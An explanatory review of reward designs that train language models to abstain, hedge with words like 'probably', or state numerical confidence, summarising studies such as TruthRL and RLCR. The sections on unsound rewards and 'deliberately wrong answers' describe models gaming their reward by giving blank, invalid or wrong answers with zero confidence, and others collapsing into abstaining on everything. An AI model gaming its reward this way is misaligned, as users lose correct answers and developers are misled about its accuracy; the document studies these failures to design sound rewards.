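The simplest experiments train a model under a single threshold. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 0.5. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets.

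Wei and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to one question and compares their rewards. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose one response in a group is an abstention and the rest are wrong. If the reward is −1 for everything except a correct answer, all the responses score the same, so training doesn't favor the abstention. With Wei and colleagues' reward, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely.

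With retrieved documents to consult, and averaged over the four question sets, the original version of the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 37.7% of questions and wrong on 54.1%. Training on correctness alone raised the correct share to 52.2%, but the model was wrong on 47.7% and almost never abstained. With Wei and colleagues' neutral reward for abstaining, it was right on 44.4%, wrong on 18.8% and declined the rest. Compared with correctness-only training, their reward lowered the correct share by 8 points and the wrong share by 29, which is worthwhile at a threshold of 0.5.

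Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As the reward rose, the share of abstentions on CRAG increased from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They conclude that the neutral reward of 0 is best, but they scored the models by correct answers minus wrong answers, which is the score that the neutral reward maximizes. If abstentions count for half a point instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores slightly higher than the neutral one, 51.6 to 49.2.

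Another variant rewarded abstaining on questions outside the model's knowledge. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question and labeled the question as unknown if none was correct. On those questions, the model earned 1 point for abstaining and lost 1 for any other response, even a correct answer. Adding these labels to the neutral reward lowered the average of correct minus wrong answers from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model learned during training.

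*TIAR* (2026) criticizes the fixed threshold of 0.5 and proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's sampled answers to a question are right. The reward is the average loss that abstaining avoids minus the average gain it gives up. If 30% of the answers are right, abstaining earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while answering earns −0.4 on average. This widens the gap between the average rewards for abstaining and answering but leaves the threshold at 0.5, because both rewards are zero when half the answers are right.

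Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties. Their main test used logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered nearly everything and was right 84% of the time. Models of the same size trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 10 were right on 95%, 97% and over 99% of the puzzles they answered. The models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they were not abstaining at random.

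A larger model trained on competition mathematics showed the same pattern. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. Mohamadi and colleagues then scored every model under every penalty. Under each penalty, the best model was usually the one trained with that penalty or a neighboring one, as expected if each model had learned roughly the right threshold.

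### When the model stops answering

A penalty can also make a model abstain on every question. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, this happened at a penalty of 20, which sets the threshold at about 0.95. *KARL* (2026) reports that it often happens even with the mild rewards of 1, 0 and −1 that Wei and colleagues used.

Under these rewards, a model can easily learn to abstain on every question, even though that is not the best policy. Suppose a model would be right 95% of the time on 40% of the questions and 5% of the time on the rest. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering everything earns an average of −0.18 per question, abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering only the first group earns 0.36. The last policy requires the model to tell the two groups apart. Until it can, abstaining more often on all questions raises its reward.

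Once the model always abstains, it stops learning, because every sampled response scores 0, none is better than the group's average, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this "abstention trap" mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The proposal is right about which policy is best, but training may get stuck before reaching it.

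A model that abstains too often can recover if it still attempts some answers. In the puzzle experiment with a penalty of 10, abstentions on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 of training and fell back to 10% by step 300, while the model still abstained on over 95% of the hard ones. The mix of sampled responses probably also helps explain why Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse that *KARL* describes under the same reward. In *KARL*, most of the training signal for abstaining came from groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, which always push the model to abstain more. Wei and colleagues found that groups with at least one correct answer reduced abstentions, and their Llama model already answered almost half of the CRAG questions correctly before training.

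Avoiding the collapse doesn't guarantee a useful model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe early runs with three models on two sets of trivia-style questions. Replacing a correctness-only reward with one that penalized errors improved the penalized score in all six cases, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. However, the trained model scored higher than a model that always abstains in only one case.

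### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A model trained for one penalty suits one kind of use. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a more flexible model at ByteDance, one that would adjust to a threshold stated in the prompt. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt along with the scoring rule, and applied Chow's penalty. The incentive was correct for every threshold, yet the model's rates of refusal and error on a test of competition problems hardly changed with t. The model also refused too often at t = 0, where a guess can never score less than an abstention, and its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained on correctness alone. Wu and colleagues concluded that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy, and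 turned to stated confidence instead.

Mohamadi and colleagues had a little more success with a model trained on five different penalties. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced Wu and colleagues' failure and traced it to a step in the standard GRPO algorithm. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. A wrong answer scores −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9, which is 0.75 points below the group average at the lower threshold and 6.75 points below at the higher one. After the division,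 a wrong answer's value is −1.73 at both thresholds. The model therefore receives the same correction in both cases, so training does little to teach it to use the threshold in the prompt.

The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. Groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some information about t, but they were rare in training and became rarer. At t = 0, wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so a group without a correct answer does nothing to discourage a habit of abstaining that the model has picked up at higher thresholds. This second problem may explain the excessive refusals.

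He and colleagues removed the division. This made the penalties at high thresholds large enough to destabilize training, so they also multiplied all rewards by a factor that gradually falls from 1 to 1 − t. The factor is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change the threshold. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

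The model thus responds to the threshold but doesn't always meet it, since 81% is short of the requested 90%. The shortfall is worst on obscure facts. On a verified version of SimpleQA, a larger model with 30 billion parameters, trained the same way, averaged −0.132 per question over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining.

The comparison runs by He and colleagues show how much the details of training matter. Restoring the division made the model ignore the threshold again. So did using the factor 1 − t from the start, which gives the bounded version of Chow's rule. With no factor at all, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. All of these runs had the same best policy, but training succeeded only when the difference between thresholds affected the model's updates strongly enough.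 The gap between abstaining and a wrong answer is 9 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1 in the bounded version, but 81 times as large in the penalty version.

Terven and colleagues' main experiment fits this account. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, with the bounded rewards and without the division. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the answer rate by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control run where the reward did not depend on the threshold. Each run used only 504 training questions, so the choice of rewards may not be the only reason the threshold had so little effect.

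### Leaving the decision to a filter

The decision to abstain can also be made outside the model that writes the answers. Terven and colleagues compared their trained models with a filter in which the original model judged whether its own answer was true. They used 500 separate questions to adjust the model's probabilities to match observed accuracy, and showed an answer only if its probability exceeded t. They also trained a "selector", a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was correct. The table gives results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

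| Method | Score per question | Answer rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best of four reinforcement learning variants | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Training the three selectors took about 2 hours in total, compared with 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. The differences among the reinforcement learning variants were too inconsistent across repeated runs to show which choices helped. The comparison doesn't show that filters are better in general, because the budgets differed and a longer or differently scaled training run might have done better.

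A filter's probabilities may not hold for new kinds of question. Terven and colleagues applied the selector to a second set, NQ-Open, without readjusting it. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original filter did, but it still scored below zero. Strict grading, which rejected some valid answers, caused part of the deficit, but correcting a reviewed sample didn't bring the score above zero. To score better than always abstaining, the selector had to keep its share of wrong answers below 35% at a threshold of 0.65 and below 15% at 0.85. Before the grading corrections, its shares were 46% and 34%.

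## Rewarding hedges such as "probably" and "unlikely"

A model that is too unsure to say plainly when a bridge opened can say "probably 1894", which tells the user more than abstaining would. To reward such hedges, a designer can treat the hedging phrases as a finite menu of reports about one claim, here that the bridge opened in 1894. The relevant belief is then the probability p that the claim is true, and each phrase covers a range of values of p.

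### One score for each boundary

For any division of the probability scale into ordered bands, a designer can build a score that rewards the honest phrase by adding up one small score per boundary. At a boundary t, phrases below the boundary get nothing, and phrases above it get 1 − t points if the claim is true and −t points if it is false. This is the bounded version of Chow's rule. If the model gives the claim probability p, choosing a phrase above the boundary adds p − t to its expected score. The phrase with the highest expected total is therefore the one whose band contains p.

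Suppose "unlikely" covers beliefs up to 0.3, "maybe" covers 0.3 to 0.7, and "likely" covers everything higher. "Unlikely" passes no boundary, so it scores 0 whether the claim is true or false. "Maybe" passes the boundary at 0.3, so it scores 0.7 if true and −0.3 if false. "Likely" passes both boundaries, so it scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 if true and −0.3 − 0.7 = −1 if false.

| Phrase | Claim true | Claim false | Expected score at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 |
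|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Maybe" | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "Likely" | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The best phrase is "unlikely" at 0.2, "maybe" at 0.5 and "likely" at 0.8. At exactly 0.3 or 0.7, two phrases tie.

Boundaries on a line never meet, so they can't create the conflicting conditions that rule out some menus when there are three or more outcomes. The designer can therefore multiply each boundary's score by any positive factor.

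These factors matter when the vocabulary is large. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses nine phrases, from "impossible" for beliefs up to 0.1 to "certain" for beliefs above 0.9. Under the plain sum, "certain" would score 4.05 if the claim is true and −3.95 if it is false. Yet a model with a belief of 0.85 would lose only 0.05 points on average by saying "certain" instead of "very likely". If users act on the word "certain", the designer could multiply the score for the boundary at 0.9 by ten, which would raise that loss to 0.5 points.

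A designer who sets the points without first choosing the bands may get a different vocabulary from the one intended. For example, a rule might give "certainly" 1 point for a true claim and −1 for a false one, "probably" half as much either way, and "possibly" a tenth as much. At belief p, the expected scores are 2p − 1, half of that and a tenth of that. "Certainly" therefore scores best at every belief above 0.5 and "possibly" at every belief below it, so "probably" is never better than both.

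If the model chooses the claim as well as the phrase, the scoring rule can also affect which claim it chooses. In the three-phrase example, the highest expected score never falls as p rises, so the model has no reason to prefer a less likely answer. Giving every phrase an extra point when the claim is false would leave the best phrase for each claim unchanged, but "unlikely" would then earn a point whenever the claim is false. A model that is 80% sure of 1894 would expect 0.8 points for "likely 1894" and a full point for "unlikely 1066", if it knows that 1066 is wrong.

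### Vocabularies that no score can elicit

The meanings of hedges overlap in ordinary speech. Suppose a designer accepts "probably" for beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8 and "likely" for beliefs from 0.6 to 0.9. Both words must then tie for the best expected score from 0.6 to 0.8. But each word's expected score is linear in the believed probability, so two words that tie throughout that range also tie everywhere else, including at 0.85, where only "likely" should be right. Frongillo and Kash prove more generally that if no two reports are interchangeable, an elicitable property of finitely many probabilities has a single correct value for almost every belief. The designer can still allow both words by giving them the same band and the same scores.

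"Uncertain" can also mean either that an event is chancy or that the speaker knows little about it, and no score can separate cases with the same probability p. Suppose one model gives a patient a 2% chance of having a rare disease because that is the rate in the population, and another gives 2% after a thorough examination. The same phrase earns both the best expected score, even if the designer would like "uncertain" from the first and "very unlikely" from the second.

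Some hedges are so vague that no outcome counts against them. "It could be 1894" fits almost any belief, so its band overlaps with all the others. How a model learns to use such a phrase depends on the grader. If a grader gives "it could be 1894" a full point when the year is right and no penalty when it is wrong, while a plain answer loses a point when wrong, the hedge scores better at every belief below 1, and the model does best to hedge everything. If the phrase scores 0 whether the year is right or wrong, it works like an abstention.

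### What models and readers mean by the words

The designer has to fix the band for each phrase, but models and users already interpret the words in their own ways. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) measured how nine models use such words, without training any of them. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as a flood or cancer, and had to pick one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was.

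GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same input. Its likelihood phrases scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that rewards using stronger phrases for higher probabilities and penalizes leaving phrases unused. They were also close to the meanings experts give these words, with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for seven other models. GPT-5.4 therefore already uses likelihood words much like a menu of ordered bands.

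The models did much worse with the phrases for certainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40, even when the researchers supplied the exact figures behind the estimates. This was partly because "highly uncertain" has no agreed meaning. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues first interpreted it as describing how much evidence the simulated forecast was worth, measured in observations. When they interpreted it as describing the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score for the same choices rose to 0.57.

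Human readers don't assign precise values to hedges either. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 560 hedged answers in seven languages. Native speakers marked the lowest and highest confidence each answer might express. The average width of these ranges was 0.23 in English, with the narrowest average in Italian (0.22) and the widest in Hindi (0.29). The nine bands that Eikema and colleagues use are only 0.10 to 0.15 wide, so one reader's range for a phrase will often span several bands.

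The readings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher values than the other groups did, while Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower values. Bands set for English phrases may therefore not fit their translations.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. They had five people rate each of 10,000 hedged sentences. Only 1,622 sentences received at least three ratings within the normal range for their level of confidence, though careless raters account for some of the disagreement.

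A designer can also let readers determine the bands by scoring the probability that a reader takes from the phrase. Under the Brier score, the model then does best to choose the phrase whose reading is closest to its belief. If all readers take "maybe" as 0.5 and "likely" as 0.8, the boundary is halfway between them, at 0.65. If readers disagree, the expected penalty for a phrase grows by the variance of its readings. With the same averages, but a variance of 0.04 for "maybe" and 0.01 for "likely", the boundary moves down to 0.6. A phrase that readers interpret in many different ways gets a narrower band. The bands form a one-dimensional power diagram, in which each phrase's site is its average reading and its weight is the negative variance.

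Band and colleagues (2024) take a related approach to longer texts. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, a text meets the standard in that work if it lets users make calibrated predictions. Eikema and colleagues report that the training combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning.

### Training on hedged examples

Eikema and colleagues trained models to imitate suitably hedged answers, without scoring the hedges against the truth. For each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, they sampled ten answers from the model. They measured the model's confidence in an answer as the share of the other samples that did not contradict it, and chose the matching one of their nine phrases. A second model added the phrase to the answer, and they then trained the original model to reproduce the hedged sentences.

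The score measures how closely the confidence suggested by the wording matches the agreement among samples. A perfect match gets 1, and wording unrelated to the agreement gets about 0.5. On PopQA, the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2 scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A different set of nine phrases scored slightly higher, at 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on one particular vocabulary.

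The method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, but it can't correct a mistaken belief. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample learns to label it "certain". The method also treats sampling frequencies as a measure of belief, which would be a poor assumption for a model whose earlier training has moved all the probability to one answer.

The trained model's wording could also confuse users. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, OLMo2 replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This correctly signals low confidence in the model's leading guess, but it sounds like a denial. On the PopQA test questions, the model described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible".

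Tao and colleagues also used imitation. They estimated the uncertainty of Qwen3-8B on 200 SimpleQA questions by sampling ten answers to each, and sorted the results into five levels. They then trained the model on 8,000 sentences that stronger models had written to express those levels. To evaluate the model's hedges, they converted each one to a number and compared it with the share of answers that were right. The average gap between the two fell from 0.440 to 0.284 on NQ-Open, but only from 0.778 to 0.755 on the rest of SimpleQA, where the questions are harder and the model remained extremely overconfident.

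Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a proper score to set a confidence number and a lookup to choose hedges that match it. They first estimate a model's confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers. A logistic regression then adjusts the estimate, using the correctness of answers to 30% of the questions in each dataset. Logistic regression normally maximizes the logarithmic score, which is proper. The method then takes from a lexicon the five hedges closest in meaning to the adjusted estimate, and another language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

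When confidence came from agreement among samples, the method reduced calibration error on the remaining questions by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. Yeh and colleagues also measured how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, and this surprise fell by 66% on two datasets and by 22% on the third. They say that the surprise measure is not a proper scoring rule and that they did not design it for training. The "readers" were three language models that had also rated the hedges for the lexicon. This may make the results look better than they would with human readers, though the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.85.

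### Scoring free text

All these menus work only if the scorer knows which phrase the model used. In free text, a program has to work this out. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, constructed proper scores for students' written reviews of each other's homework, with the instructor's review as the outcome. A language model first lists the points that instructors raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether the student agrees, disagrees or says nothing on each point.

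Lu and colleagues chose the scores for every point so that a student who is sure does best by saying so, and a student who knows only how often such proofs are correct does best by giving no opinion. Among the scores that meet these conditions, they picked those closest to the instructors' grades for the reviews. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.717 with those grades, compared with 0.294 for the best earlier proper score. They optimized the scoring rule but did not train a model on it.

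Lu and colleagues leave graded hedges out of their method. They note that "the base case is likely correct" could stand for a probability of 70%, but the students in their data almost always took a clear position or none, so the method allows only three readings. This restriction makes the method robust to misreading. They cite a theorem by Wu and Hartline that the score remains proper as long as the language model misreads each report less than half the time.

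A larger menu of phrases is more sensitive to misreading. In the example with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, suppose the program reads "maybe" as "likely" one time in five. The expected score for writing "maybe" becomes 0.8(p − 0.3) + 0.2(2p − 1) = 1.2p − 0.44, which is positive only when p exceeds about 0.37. The boundary between "unlikely" and "maybe" therefore moves up from 0.3, and a model with a belief of 0.35 now does best to say "unlikely".

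Tao and colleagues trained a small program that converts hedged sentences to numbers quickly enough for use during training. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. They tested it only on sentences that passed their check for rater agreement, so its errors on more ambiguous wording are probably larger.

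## Rewarding an answer with a numerical confidence

A numerical confidence, as in "1894, 70% confident", needs no interpretation, and for any given answer a strictly proper score makes the honest number the best report. But the model also chooses the answer. Unlike a meteorologist, who can't change the weather by forecasting rain, the model picks the event whose probability it reports, which is that the grader will accept its answer.

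Suppose the Brier score is the whole reward, and the model gives 1894 a probability of 0.7. Answering "1894" with confidence 0.7 has an expected score of −0.21. Answering "the year 3000" with confidence 0 scores exactly 0, the highest score possible. The stated confidence is honest in both cases, so the Brier score's propriety doesn't prevent the model from choosing the second answer. The model can therefore maximize its reward by giving a wrong or blank answer to every question and reporting confidence 0.

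### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove this incentive by adding one point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)².

A correct answer therefore earns 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². For an answer that the model believes correct with probability p, the expected reward is

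p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero when c = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best to report its honest confidence, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best to give the answer it considers most likely. "1894, 70%" now has an expected reward of 0.49, while "the year 3000, 0%" still has an expected reward of 0. This reward is the same, up to a factor of two, as the earlier score for a concert venue and its expected payoff, with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer.

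The correctness point has to be large enough relative to the confidence score. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under four designs.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier score | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
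| Correctness + logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

If the designer doubles the Brier term to put more emphasis on calibration, a model whose best answer has a 0.3 probability of being correct gets an expected reward of −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Giving the wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer's probability of being correct is below 0.5, or below about 0.65 with the logarithmic score.

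Damani and colleagues prove that a fixed bonus for correctness works if, at every confidence level c, it is at least as large as the penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. Under the Brier score, that difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough at every confidence level.

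### Conditions for a sound reward

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, gives conditions for any smooth reward of this kind. Write f(c) for the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. For the honest confidence to be a best report, the slopes of the two functions must satisfy

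f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0.

The equation means that when c is the honest confidence, reporting a slightly higher one must bring equal expected gains and losses. At a confidence of 0.8, correct answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so the reward for a wrong answer must fall four times as fast as the reward for a correct one rises. The inequality means that raising the confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. If the common value is negative everywhere, the honest confidence is the only report that maximizes the expected reward.

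Because the model also chooses its answer, the scoring rule must also reward a correct answer at least as much as a wrong one as the confidence approaches 0. The expected reward for an honest report changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so a likelier answer has a higher expected reward only while this difference is positive. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the difference is smallest at 0, so it is enough to check it there.

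RLCR just passes, because correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. With the doubled Brier term, the reward fails because a correct answer earns −1 there and a wrong one earns 0. A reward can penalize wrong answers without limit and still meet every condition. Tan and colleagues also test one such reward, a "Brier-log hybrid" that gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as its confidence c approaches 1. The logarithmic score fails because it also penalizes correct answers without limit as confidence approaches 0.

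Models usually state confidence in whole percentages. Tan and colleagues show that under a sound reward, the best percentage to report is one of the two nearest to the model's belief. The reward also depends on the grader's verdict, so it elicits the model's probability that the grader will accept the answer. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten at random and accepts no wrong ones, the best report is 0.9 times the model's probability of being right.

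### Averaging the abstention rule over thresholds

A designer can also build these rewards from the rule for abstaining. Imagine many users, each with a threshold t, who see the model's answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. Score each user separately by the bounded version of Chow's rule, treating a hidden answer as an abstention. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the total rewards are

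f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t)(1 − t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)t dt.

A numerical confidence c can be scored like a hedge, with a boundary at every point of the scale. An equal weight of 2 on every threshold gives 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues derived the same reward after their attempt to put thresholds in the prompt failed. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, then averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1.

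The idea of building a proper score from many yes/no decisions is much older. Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived nearly the same integrals in 1966, and Schervish generalized the result in 1989. Tan and colleagues add the link to accuracy by proving that every sound reward is a weighted sum of abstention rules, plus fixed amounts for correct and wrong answers, with the amount for a correct answer at least as large as the amount for a wrong one.

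The result of averaging equally over thresholds depends on how the designer scales the rule. In the penalty version, the stakes grow with the threshold, so an equal average gives the Brier-log hybrid instead of RLCR.

The weights determine which errors in confidence are expensive. If the belief is p and the report is c, the expected loss is

∫ w(t)(t − p) dt, taken from p to c.

Only thresholds between the belief and the report contribute to the loss from misreporting, because only users with those thresholds make the wrong decision. Under RLCR, reporting 0.95 at a belief of 0.85 lowers the expected reward by 0.01, and so does reporting 0.35 at a belief of 0.25. If many users act on answers with a confidence of about 0.9, the designer could add a weight of 20 to the thresholds between 0.88 and 0.92. The overstatement at 0.85 would then lower the expected reward by 0.05, while the one at 0.25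 would still lower it by 0.01.

Tan and colleagues arrange their rewards on a spectrum, from those that penalize overconfidence least to those that penalize it most. At a belief of 0.7, reports that are off by 0.2 cost the following:

| Reward | Weight on thresholds | Loss from reporting 0.9 | Loss from reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | all at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | more on low thresholds | 0.018 | 0.024 |
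| RLCR | equal | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | more on high thresholds | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Under each of these rewards except the correctness-only one, a model does best only by reporting its honest confidence. The differences between the rewards matter when a model can't report its belief exactly, because a reward can penalize overstating confidence less than understating it, or the reverse. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with three small models, rewards nearer the overconfident end generally produced more overconfident models. The exception was one model on a set of hard mathematics problems, where many of its responses had an invalid format.

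It is also easy to add an option to abstain to the RLCR reward. An answer given with honest confidence p earns p² on average, so a fixed reward of t² for abstaining makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t. For a threshold of 0.75, abstaining should earn 0.5625 points.

### Deliberately wrong answers in practice

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit an unsound reward even if the model never plans to. The model only has to produce a few blank or false answers with low confidence during training, which then score above average. Damani and colleagues took a model that they had already trained to answer correctly and continued training it with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

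They then tested the logarithmic score with a bonus for correctness. In a simple prediction task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. So few draws reveal little about the distribution, so most good predictions had a low chance of being right. The model soon answered "−1", an invalid option, with confidence 0 on nearly every question. The prompt had offered that response for cases of real doubt, which made the loophole easy to find. With the RLCR reward, the model kept making predictions and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fall into this pattern. It answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% with RLCR.

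Tan and colleagues did find the problem on realistic questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with a range of rewards. In one version of HotpotQA, they removed two source texts from each question. Easy questions kept both relevant texts, medium questions lost one, and hard questions lost both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on this set and on the easiest third of DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

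| Reward | Sound? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easiest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | for accuracy only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| RLCR | yes | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Brier-log hybrid | yes | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier score | no | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | no | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

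With the doubled Brier term, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on the hard ones. This fits the theory, since giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. Some of the trained model's responses were just "Unknown", with confidence 0. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss a loss concentrated on hard questions, especially if accuracy on other questions was rising.

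An unsound reward doesn't always do this damage. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term left accuracy almost unchanged, even on the hardest third, where the model was right only 32% of the time. Tan and colleagues don't establish when the exploit appears. Accuracy can also fall when the reward is sound. Training with the hybrid lowered accuracy by 20 points on the easiest DeepMath problems, although the hybrid gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

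The logarithmic score can be made safe in practice by limiting how low the stated confidence can go. Tan and colleagues divided the score by ln 202, or about 5.3, before adding the correctness point, which is equivalent to giving a bonus of 5.3 points. An honest attempt then has a lower expected reward than a worse one only when the model's belief that its answer is correct is below 1/203. The model could not state a confidence below 1/202, so it could not exploit this range, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

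### Results with the RLCR reward

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs missing. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence. They trained a separate copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers grouped by confidence. The ranking score is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

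| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

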